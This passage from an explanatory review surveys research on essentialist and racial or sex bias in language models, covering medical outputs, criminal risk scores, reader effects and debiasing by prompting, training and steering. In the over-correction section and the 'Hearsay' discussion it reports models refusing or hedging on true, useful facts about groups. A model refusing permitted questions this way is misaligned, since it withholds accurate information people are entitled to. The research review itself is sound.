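A doctor who relied on GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would think she had to wait. The adjustment is essentialist because it treats every Black patient's body as different in the same way, whatever their build. But race was not the only problem with these estimates. GPT-4's scores averaged 112 and Claude's 109, compared with 93 under the 2021 formula, so both models would have misled doctors about white patients too. Laboratories normally calculate the score with ordinary software, which limits the harm a chatbot can do here.

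### Exaggerated differences in disease

GPT-4 also misrepresented which patients get which diseases. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had it write 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 diseases. For 16 of them, the mix of patients differed significantly from the real mix in the United States. The two exceptions were prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, where GPT-4 was unlikely to get the patient's sex wrong.

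Only some of these differences exaggerated real ones. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black people, and GPT-4 made the patient Black 97 per cent of the time. It made 96 per cent of multiple sclerosis patients women, who do get the disease more often. But it also made too many of the colon cancer and COVID-19 patients men, although both diseases affect the sexes about equally.

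Part of the exaggeration may come from models making the same best guess every time, as with the simulated survey respondents. If 70 per cent of the people with a disease are women, a model that always picks the likelier sex will describe only women. None of those descriptions is wrong, but a medical student who learns from them may be slow to recognize the disease in a man. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, a 2026 study, describes a similar problem in mental health. Four models produced 28,800 responses about simulated patients, and the individual profiles were convincing, but together they didn't match any real population.

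Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or sex. In seven of them, this significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 84 per cent of Black men and 64 per cent of Hispanic and Asian men. In the remaining answers about these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across the cases, GPT-4 did not consistently do better for groups in which the correct disease is more common, which counts against the obvious explanation that infection rates differ.

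In a third test, GPT-4 rated statements about patients, such as that a patient was exaggerating pain, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral. Race or sex significantly changed its ratings on 5 of 22 questions, though in different directions. For exaggerating pain, it gave white men 3.84 and Black women 2.24, the reverse of the usual bias among doctors. For abusing the painkiller Percocet, it gave Black men 2.80, which is below neutral but higher than its ratings for women of any group. The rating for Black men differed significantly only from those for women, so the differences may have as much to do with sex as with race.

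### Newer models

Retests of newer models have had mixed results. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, repeated the first test on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. For all ten diseases they tried, every model's mix of patients differed significantly from the real distribution, even though the prompt included an instruction to follow it. Their measure shows the size of the mismatch but not whether the models exaggerated real differences. On diagnosis, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant racial differences, while Grok 3 showed eight.

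The most thorough retest, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found almost no racial or sex bias. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 56 cases of patients in pain, and compared each patient with a white man whose case was otherwise identical. After correction for the number of tests, none of 1,386 comparisons across all 17 models was significant. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

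The results for opioids are less certain. The first part of the study, which covered four models, could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points. That is larger than some gaps in human care. In one emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45 per cent of women received an opioid, compared with 56 per cent of men with similar pain. But the choice of model clearly mattered more than the patient's race. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

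The radiology study *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in accuracy for GPT-5 working from text, and a few small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of its 108 comparisons of this kind showed significant differences, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Models seem to rely on race more when they know little else about the patient. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) asked three models to diagnose medical images that were never attached. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time when asked about a "skin mole" without a description of the patient. When the prompt added "I am a 65-year-old white man", the model diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 answers. Changing "mole" to "lesion" made it refuse every time. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis from missing chest X-rays in 77 per cent of answers for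 32-year-old Black men and women, but also in 53 per cent for white women of that age. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused.

Vohra notes that older white men do get melanoma more often, and that the experiment can't separate bias from accurate knowledge of disease rates. This caveat seems too lenient, because most moles are harmless even on older white men, and sarcoidosis is rare in every group. Accurate disease rates would justify rating these conditions as slightly more likely, but not as the most likely diagnosis.

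The retest closest to essentialism concerns childhood obesity. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) described pairs of ten-year-olds to seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. They gave the children's race or household income, stated that "all other conditions are equal", and asked which child had the higher risk. The models chose the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions. That choice isn't essentialist, because low income is a circumstance. But most of the models also rated Black and Hispanic children as higher risk than white children in most of the areas tested, such as diet and sleep.

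Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, and Wang and colleagues attribute such patterns to unequal circumstances. In the prompt, however, the children's circumstances were equal. A model that still chooses the Black child has either ignored this condition or attributed the extra risk to something about Black children themselves. Asking the models to explain their choice would help distinguish between these possibilities. The models may also have chosen a child because the prompt asked which one was at higher risk, rather than whether either was.

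### Judging people by old records

A blood test can correct a wrong estimate of someone's kidney function, but few tests can show that a person's character has changed. In *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (October 2026), Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann argued that predictive systems could make judgements of character last indefinitely. They draw on Hegel's description of a "hard heart", a judge who treats a single deed as the whole truth about the person who did it. They also draw on Hannah Arendt's warning that no one can undo an act, so without forgiveness it may go on determining what happens to the person.

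Fenwick and colleagues think a risk score can combine both dangers. Officials start to treat "high risk" as a description of the person, then rely on it in one decision after another. Police watch the person more closely and record more incidents. Employers and landlords turn the person away, which makes another offence more likely, and the system then counts each new record as confirmation. Illinois courts did much the same when they sent girls back to the homes they had fled and held each new escape against them. A human judge may forget an old offence or notice that someone has changed, but a computer system revises its score only if someone has designed it to. Fenwick and colleagues call a system that can't do this a "technological hard heart".

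Past conduct does predict future conduct. Someone with several recent violent offences is more dangerous than average, and a parole board that ignored this would put people at risk. Fenwick and colleagues accept this, but argue that a conviction becomes less informative after years of lawful conduct. Suppose that half of the people convicted last year will offend again, compared with a tenth of those who have stayed out of trouble for fifteen years. If a system's data covers equal numbers of both groups but records only that each person has one conviction, it will give everyone a risk of 30 per cent. This is too high for the people who have changed and too low for the recent offenders. Adding the date of the conviction corrects both errors, which is a reason to include it even for someone who doesn't believe in forgiveness.

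Forgiveness matters when an old record still weakly predicts reoffending. If people with a twenty-year-old theft conviction were slightly more likely to steal than people with no record, an employer interested only in accuracy would keep using the conviction. Fenwick and colleagues would limit how long records can be used in particular decisions, but let the state keep them. This is persuasive for a warehouse job and less so for work with children after an offence against a child, and they accept that a longer limit may be justified when the risk is closely related to the offence. Exclusion may also cause some of the remaining risk, since people whom employers keep rejecting have fewer ways to earn a living.

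Fenwick and colleagues also accept the objection that algorithms are easier to correct than people, and use it to support their proposal. They argue that a designer can make a risk label expire unless someone renews it, whereas nobody can order a judge to forget. Expiry is easier to build into a scoring formula than into a language model, because nobody has written down how much weight a language model gives to an old conviction.

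Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test any models. But the undated arrests in the simulated hearing illustrate one part of the problem, because the model's input didn't show whether the arrests were old.

### Do readers become more essentialist?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading a language model's writing about a group makes people more essentialist. The nearest studies measure stereotyping. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, then did the same for new faces with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In two of the experiments the advice was a pair of recommended traits, and in the other two it was a description that GPT-3.5 had written around traits the researchers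 chose.

Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes removed the original bias and even reversed it, though people followed it less readily. This contradicting advice was more persuasive when GPT-3.5 explained it than when the traits appeared without an explanation. But participants made each choice with the advice in front of them, so they may have followed it without changing their minds about men and women. Someone can also choose "gentle" for a woman without thinking that women are born gentle.

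*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* comes closer to measuring belief. Its four experiments, with 2,774 American adults, included a chatbot that repeated the stereotype that men are better at mathematics. Conservative women thought the claim was more accurate when the chatbot had humanlike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. When the chatbot repeated a stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, there was an indirect effect on liberal women. The experiments mainly compared a more humanlike chatbot with a less humanlike one, so they show that presentation can affect belief, but they don't measure how much people would have believed the stereotypes without a chatbot.

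There is also some evidence that people resist biased output. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) used statements about gender from Google's autocomplete. Telling participants that the statements might come from an AI did not significantly influence them. When participants had no information about the source, they agreed more with unbiased statements than with the AI-generated ones.

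In the Zarpie experiments, generic sentences were enough to change how people saw an invented group, so there is reason to expect a model's generics to have some effect on essentialism. But a chatbot's answer about women may change little, because the adults who read it already know many women. Researchers could test this by having people read a model's summaries of the same facts with and without generics, then asking them a week later whether the traits are inborn and whether they can change. The test should include both an invented group and a real one.

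### The cost of over-correction

A developer could avoid many of these harms by training a model to refuse every general statement about groups, but that model couldn't correct the false beliefs that lead some people to ask about groups. Young and Matthews cite a 2016 study in which half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. When Omiye and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether Black and white patients have different pain thresholds, it correctly answered no in all five runs and explained the harm that unequal pain treatment does.

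The finding that doctors undertreat Black patients' pain is itself a general statement about a group, and hospitals need to know it before they can correct the problem. The same is true of many facts about disadvantage, including the risks women face at night that ChatGPT-3.5 hedged about or refused to state.

Some generalizations about people's bodies are true. In 2013, US regulators halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women because women on average clear it more slowly and may still be drowsy when they drive the next morning. A model that wouldn't generalize about women's bodies would leave out this warning.

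Over-correction can also produce new errors. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it overrepresented Black and female patients for every disease, whatever the real rates were. PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* describes an experiment in which models constantly attributed a sentence about loving football to a female writer. The sentence gave no good evidence of the writer's sex, though some people may prefer this mistake to the old stereotype.

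A patient who asks about sarcoidosis needs to know that it is more common among Black Americans but still rare, and that white people get it too. These statements describe groups without implying that any group has a fixed nature.

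## Can training or prompting reduce it?

A method for reducing essentialist output must lead the model to make fewer essentialist judgements on tests unlike the examples its developers used, while still letting it make true general statements about groups. Suppose developers train a model to reject sentences such as "Women are bad drivers". They have only taught it to avoid one type of sentence unless it also changes its answers to quite different questions, such as whether an adopted child will grow up with the religion of her birth parents, or how likely a bully is to bully again after six months of good behaviour.

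No published study seems to have trained a model against essentialism and then measured its essentialism. Researchers have tried to reduce related faults, mostly stereotyping, but their results are indirect evidence because a model can stop repeating a stereotype without changing how it explains people's traits.

### Prompting

The prompting method closest to this subject comes from research on disaster messages. In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) developed a method based on having the model write down what a user is trying to achieve before classifying the user's post. They tested it on small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. In one example, someone posted a link during a wildfire for anyone whose horses needed shelter. Llama 3 classified the post as a request for help when told only to think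 step by step, but correctly classified it as an offer when it first wrote down the user's goal.

The model writes its own hint, then uses it to classify the message. The hint is the user's goal when the task is to classify whether someone is seeking or offering help, and the researchers count this goal as a personal cause. The hint is a summary of the message when the task is to identify its topic, such as donations or damaged infrastructure, and this summary supplies the situational cause. The model never gets both hints for the same task, so the method doesn't make it weigh personal causes against situational ones.

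The hints improved all three models on all four sets of English messages. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give each category equal weight. Llama 3's score for seeking and offering help rose from 80.8 to 88.7 on messages about one fire and from 82.5 to 86.2 on messages about another. Gains on topics were generally smaller. For example, Mistral's score rose from 81.0 to 82.8. In Spanish, Italian and Haitian Creole, the method scored highest in eight of twelve comparisons.

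This is evidence that the models classified messages better, but not that they became less essentialist. Salemi and colleagues infer bias from wrong answers, so any hint that made a message clearer would seem to reduce bias. They also think the models paid too little attention to people's goals, which is nearly the opposite of the fundamental attribution error. A goal isn't a fixed trait, since someone who offers shelter today may need it tomorrow. A researcher could adapt the method by having a model list a bully's circumstances, and any changes in them, before it predicts how he will behave at eighteen.

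Prompting has had much larger effects on tests of stereotyping. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods. In one question, a person who jogs after work shares an office with a person who uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say which of them is productive. Nothing in the question gives the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers the researchers counted as free of bias, for two of the seven models they tested.

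| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 50 |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 53 | 61 |
| Prompt: review your answer | 83 | 91 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 96 | 78 |
| Prompt: think step by step to avoid bias | 83 | 92 |
| Training: good examples | 52 | 40 |
| Training: preferences | 59 | 46 |
| Training: weight editing | 83 | 47 |

The test counted an answer as free of bias if the model either declined to choose or chose against the stereotype. A model that picked at random between the stereotyped answer and its opposite would therefore score about 50, close to where both models started. A model that refused every question would score 100, and so would one that always called the wheelchair user productive, despite having no evidence. The researchers used only questions without enough information to answer, so their test can't show whether a model would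 still state a true generalization.

Asking a model to check its own answer can also make its results worse. Doing so raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 30 points in the table, but in *Self-Debias* (2026) a request to self-correct lowered the same model's score by 9.5 points on average. In Salemi and colleagues' experiments, asking for an answer without bias tended to help Gemma and hurt Mistral.

More detailed instructions seem to work better. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turns five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step procedures. The model answers a question, then follows the steps to revise its answer. Individuation, the technique most opposed to essentialism, has the model attend to the individual instead of the group, gather details about that person, and adjust its judgement. The others have it replace a stereotype,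 imagine someone who doesn't fit the stereotype, take the person's perspective, or recall a good experience with a member of the group.

The team tested two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B on five tests of bias. Guided revision alone and guided revision combined with training had the two best average ranks for every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods. Guided revision also preserved accuracy on commonsense and school science questions, while some other methods matched it on bias but got many more of those questions wrong.

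Individuation did no better than the other techniques, and all five had similar effects on the one model for which the team compared them in detail. Even recalling a good experience with someone worked well, although a language model has no such experience to recall. The techniques may therefore work for a simpler reason than the one psychologists give for people, perhaps because they make the model name the stereotype before it answers again. A plain request to remove bias did worse, so the extra steps do seem to help.

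### Answering an essentialist statement

A model may also have to respond to someone else's essentialism, for example when a user writes that Scots are drunkards. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, compared five kinds of reply, which for this example would run roughly as follows:

- Lots of people can be drunkards.
- Americans can also be drunkards.
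- Scottish babies are not drunkards.
- Ewan McGregor is not a drunkard.
- All groups of people deserve tolerance.

The researchers collected 227 pairs of an online text and a stereotype it implied, about 25 groups. Crowdworkers acting as content moderators picked their first and second choices from the machine-written replies. They liked the "lots of people" reply best and the two kinds of counterexample least.

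GPT-3 had supplied the names for the counterexamples, and some were absurd. For one stereotype about Ethiopians, it offered Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as exceptions. But the order of preference stayed the same when the researchers left out replies that the crowdworkers had marked as incorrect. Crowdworkers who agreed with a stereotype are the people whose minds a reply would have to change, and they liked "lots of people" even more and counterexamples even less.

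Allaway and colleagues conclude that widening the claim is much more effective than giving counterexamples, but they measured only which replies people preferred, not whether reading them changed anyone's belief. People may prefer a reply because it offends no one. Widening the claim also addresses only part of essentialism, since someone could accept that lots of people are drunkards and still think they were all born that way.

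In the Zarpie experiments, correcting "Zarpies" to "this Zarpie" worked better than disputing the trait. A model could similarly reply that some Scots drink too much, as some people do everywhere. It should be more careful about blaming the drinking on unemployment or poverty, because explaining a trait by circumstances slightly increased essentialist readings when the group was real.

Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, came closer to this idea. They labelled hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian by whether the stereotype was about everyone in the group, the group in general, or the group's fixed nature, which they called essentialist. Of the English messages, 89 were essentialist and 339 were about the group in general. They then gave small open models the label and the type of trait (such as criminality or low intelligence) and asked for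 a reply to the message. They didn't tell the models to limit the stereotype's scope, but in the examples they print, the replies dispute the generalization directly.

Three native speakers per language rated replies to 25 messages on a five-point scale. Adding the labels and a one-sentence statement of the stereotype raised the average rating from 3.89 to 4.63 in English, from 3.57 to 4.34 in Spanish and from 3.82 to 4.68 in Italian. The statement alone made almost no difference in Spanish and lowered the ratings in English and Italian, so most of the increase came from the labels.

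Length may account for some of the improvement. Two of the six ratings reward the number of facts or arguments in a reply, and in one printed example the reply written with labels is more than twice as long as the one without. The raters also estimated how persuasive each reply would be to other people, so, as with the earlier study, we don't know whether the replies would make anyone less essentialist.

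### Training

Training could have a more lasting effect than a prompt, because it changes the model's weights and doesn't depend on anyone remembering the right instructions. The simplest method is fine-tuning on counter-examples, where developers collect answers they like and train the model to make them more likely. *BiasFreeBench*, for example, trained models to follow a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work with one about a young woman who has perfect vision.

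Preference training uses pairs of answers. Here the woman was the good answer, and an older white man with glasses was the bad one. A common form of the method increases this margin:

m = log [P_after(good) / P_before(good)] − log [P_after(bad) / P_before(bad)]

The margin grows when training makes the good answer more probable, the bad one less probable, or both. A larger margin always counts as an improvement, so training doesn't automatically stop when the two answers are equally likely. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotyped sentences kept falling during training and would reverse without careful tuning. This is one way to produce over-correction, such as attributing a love of football to women.

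Neither method, applied to these examples, addresses how a model explains a trait. A model could learn to describe more physicists as women and still attribute the shortage of women in physics to women's nature. To change that, developers would need pairs of sentences that explain the same behaviour differently, such as "He bullies because he is that sort of boy" and "He has been bullying since he changed schools." They would also need cases where a lasting trait is the correct explanation, such as colour blindness, or the model might learn to call everything changeable.

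The first two training methods in the table above did little for Llama-3.1-8B and made Qwen3-8B worse. Weight editing did better on Llama. It trains a deliberately biased copy of the model, measures how the copy's internal numbers differ from the original's, and changes the original's numbers by the same amount in the opposite direction. But it also cut Llama's accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test by 34 percentage points.

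Several studies have tested whether training against one bias reduces others. In *BiasFreeBench*, preference training on gender alone did about as well across nine types of bias as training on all the available types, while fine-tuning on good examples worked best with all of them. The gains came mainly from Llama, as nearly all the trained versions of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored below the original. In *Debias It Yourself*, training on gender reduced bias on other dimensions by up to 14.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, though training without guided revision generally brought only modest gains. *Open-DeBias* (2025) trained small add-ons for two older models on five categories, such as age and weather, and tested them on 26 others. DeBERTa's score on cleanliness, one of the untrained categories, rose from .12 to .77.

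Training a model against some biases doesn't always reduce others, though. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers, and that can favour longer answers or go along with the majority. A critic model trained on four such biases made the grading worse in five of nine tests on biases it hadn't been trained on. Having the grading model correct itself improved the grading in all nine.

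These tests covered new topics but otherwise resembled the training. A model trained on stereotypes about women was then tested on stereotypes about age or religion, and it could succeed by learning to avoid stereotypes in general. None of the studies tested whether the models had also become less likely to treat a person's traits as inborn or permanent. *Debias It Yourself* acknowledges that its results don't show whether its models process social information differently or have only become better at producing high-scoring answers.

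### Steering

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding something to its internal numbers while it writes. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this for forgiveness in one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They had it respond to 50 dilemmas under instructions to be forgiving and under instructions to be unforgiving. Then they averaged the internal numbers for each kind of response at one layer and took the difference:

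x = average(forgiving) − average(unforgiving)

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. To steer the model, they added a multiple of x at the same layer each time it wrote something:

a_new = a + βx

Steering with a positive β should make the model more forgiving, and with a negative β less so. The same method had worked fairly well for altruism. When the model had $100 and could give away any amount, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with β at 3.

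Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the responses steered toward forgiveness as more forgiving in every game. But in several games, including one in which the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, the steered model's choices became less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30, so a test based only on its explanations would have counted the steering as a success. Without steering, the model was more likely to sympathize with the other player and consider what it might gain by investing.

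Steering can be very effective at changing how a model writes. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) found that it produced intended personality traits in free writing better than prompting did in 11 of 14 models. However, essentialism is a belief about other people, and Sun and Zhang found that the directions for the model's own altruism and forgiveness were partly distinct from those for what it expects of others. A direction against essentialism would therefore have to come from judgements about whether other people can change. Forgiveness would also be a poor substitute because people can forgive someone and still be sure that person will do the same thing again.

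### When training makes it worse

Fine-tuning can also introduce essentialism that developers never intended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of ordinary questions and answers. One set contained 200 right-leaning answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible, didn't mention race, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Yet models trained on right-leaning economics explained differences between racial groups partly by heredity, in some cases after a leading question. The original model had dismissed one such claim.

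The researchers also gave each model 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
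| Musical taste, right-coded | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Musical taste, left-coded | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The highest score for hard-right views in the table came from 100 short answers that favoured country music over hip-hop. But the hard-right prompts cover antisemitism, white nationalism and hostility to transgender people as well as race science, so these scores don't measure essentialism separately.

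The table also suggests that the data's political slant explains only part of the result. Balanced answers about economics raised the hard-right score exactly as much as right-leaning ones did, and right-leaning answers raised the hard-left score even more than the hard-right one. Fine-tuning may have made the model more willing to go along with extreme questions of any kind. The slant mattered more on ordinary subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Right-leaning economics answers moved the model's average position right by 0.19 on a 0-to-1 scale, and left-leaning ones moved it left by 0.17. In Gemma-3 12B, the corresponding shifts were smaller, 0.04 and 0.09.

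Putting five of the training examples in a prompt moved the model in the same direction, but much less on unrelated topics. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data helped only partly. The right-leaning model still showed a significant shift on two of ten topics, and the left-leaning model did on all ten.

The workplace data is the most relevant for training a model against essentialism. Its 50 answers recast problems with individual employees as problems with the system around them, much as a developer might do to make a model consider circumstances. After training on this data, the model's hard-right score hardly changed, perhaps because it was already low, but its hard-left score tripled. On ordinary topics, it moved left almost as far as the model trained on left-leaning economics. The training answers had a progressive slant in other respects too, so the emphasis on circumstances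 may not be the cause. Still, a developer who trains a model to explain behaviour by circumstances should check whether its politics have also changed.

### Choosing a method

For developers who need a method now, guided revision has the best evidence, because it reduced stereotyping in three models without making them worse at reasoning. Its main drawbacks are that the model has to produce a second answer every time and that nobody has tested it on explanations of character. Preference training doesn't need a second answer and can transfer to new topics, but its gains are less reliable and it can reverse a bias. Steering is the least suitable for decisions about people, because a model's explanations and choices can easily move in opposite directions.

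Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, doubts that any of these methods can solve the problem. Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. They also tend to wear blue at work and a dress on formal occasions, but only because of how society is now. A model learns all three facts from patterns in text, and Resnik argues that it has no basis for telling them apart. It therefore can't distinguish acceptable inferences, such as using blue clothes as a clue to someone's job, from unacceptable ones, such as assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik also cites the finding that models trained to praise African Americans by name remained prejudiced against their dialect.

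This argument is persuasive as a warning against expecting a complete cure, but less so as a claim about what models can learn, because GPT-4 did distinguish traits tied to a kind from traits that are merely common. Resnik allows that a model may describe such a difference correctly while its underlying biases remain. Researchers can test whether the model also uses the difference when it makes a decision.

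Researchers could start by training one copy of a model on contrasting explanations of the same behaviour, including some for traits that are inborn, and another copy on the same number of unrelated examples. Both copies would then predict whether a boy who bullies others will still be a bully at eighteen, with and without being told that he has behaved well for six months. They would also answer questions about adopted children and about true differences between groups. If the good months changed the first copy's prediction more than the second's, and the first copy still got the true differences right, that would be the first direct evidence that training can make a model less essentialist.
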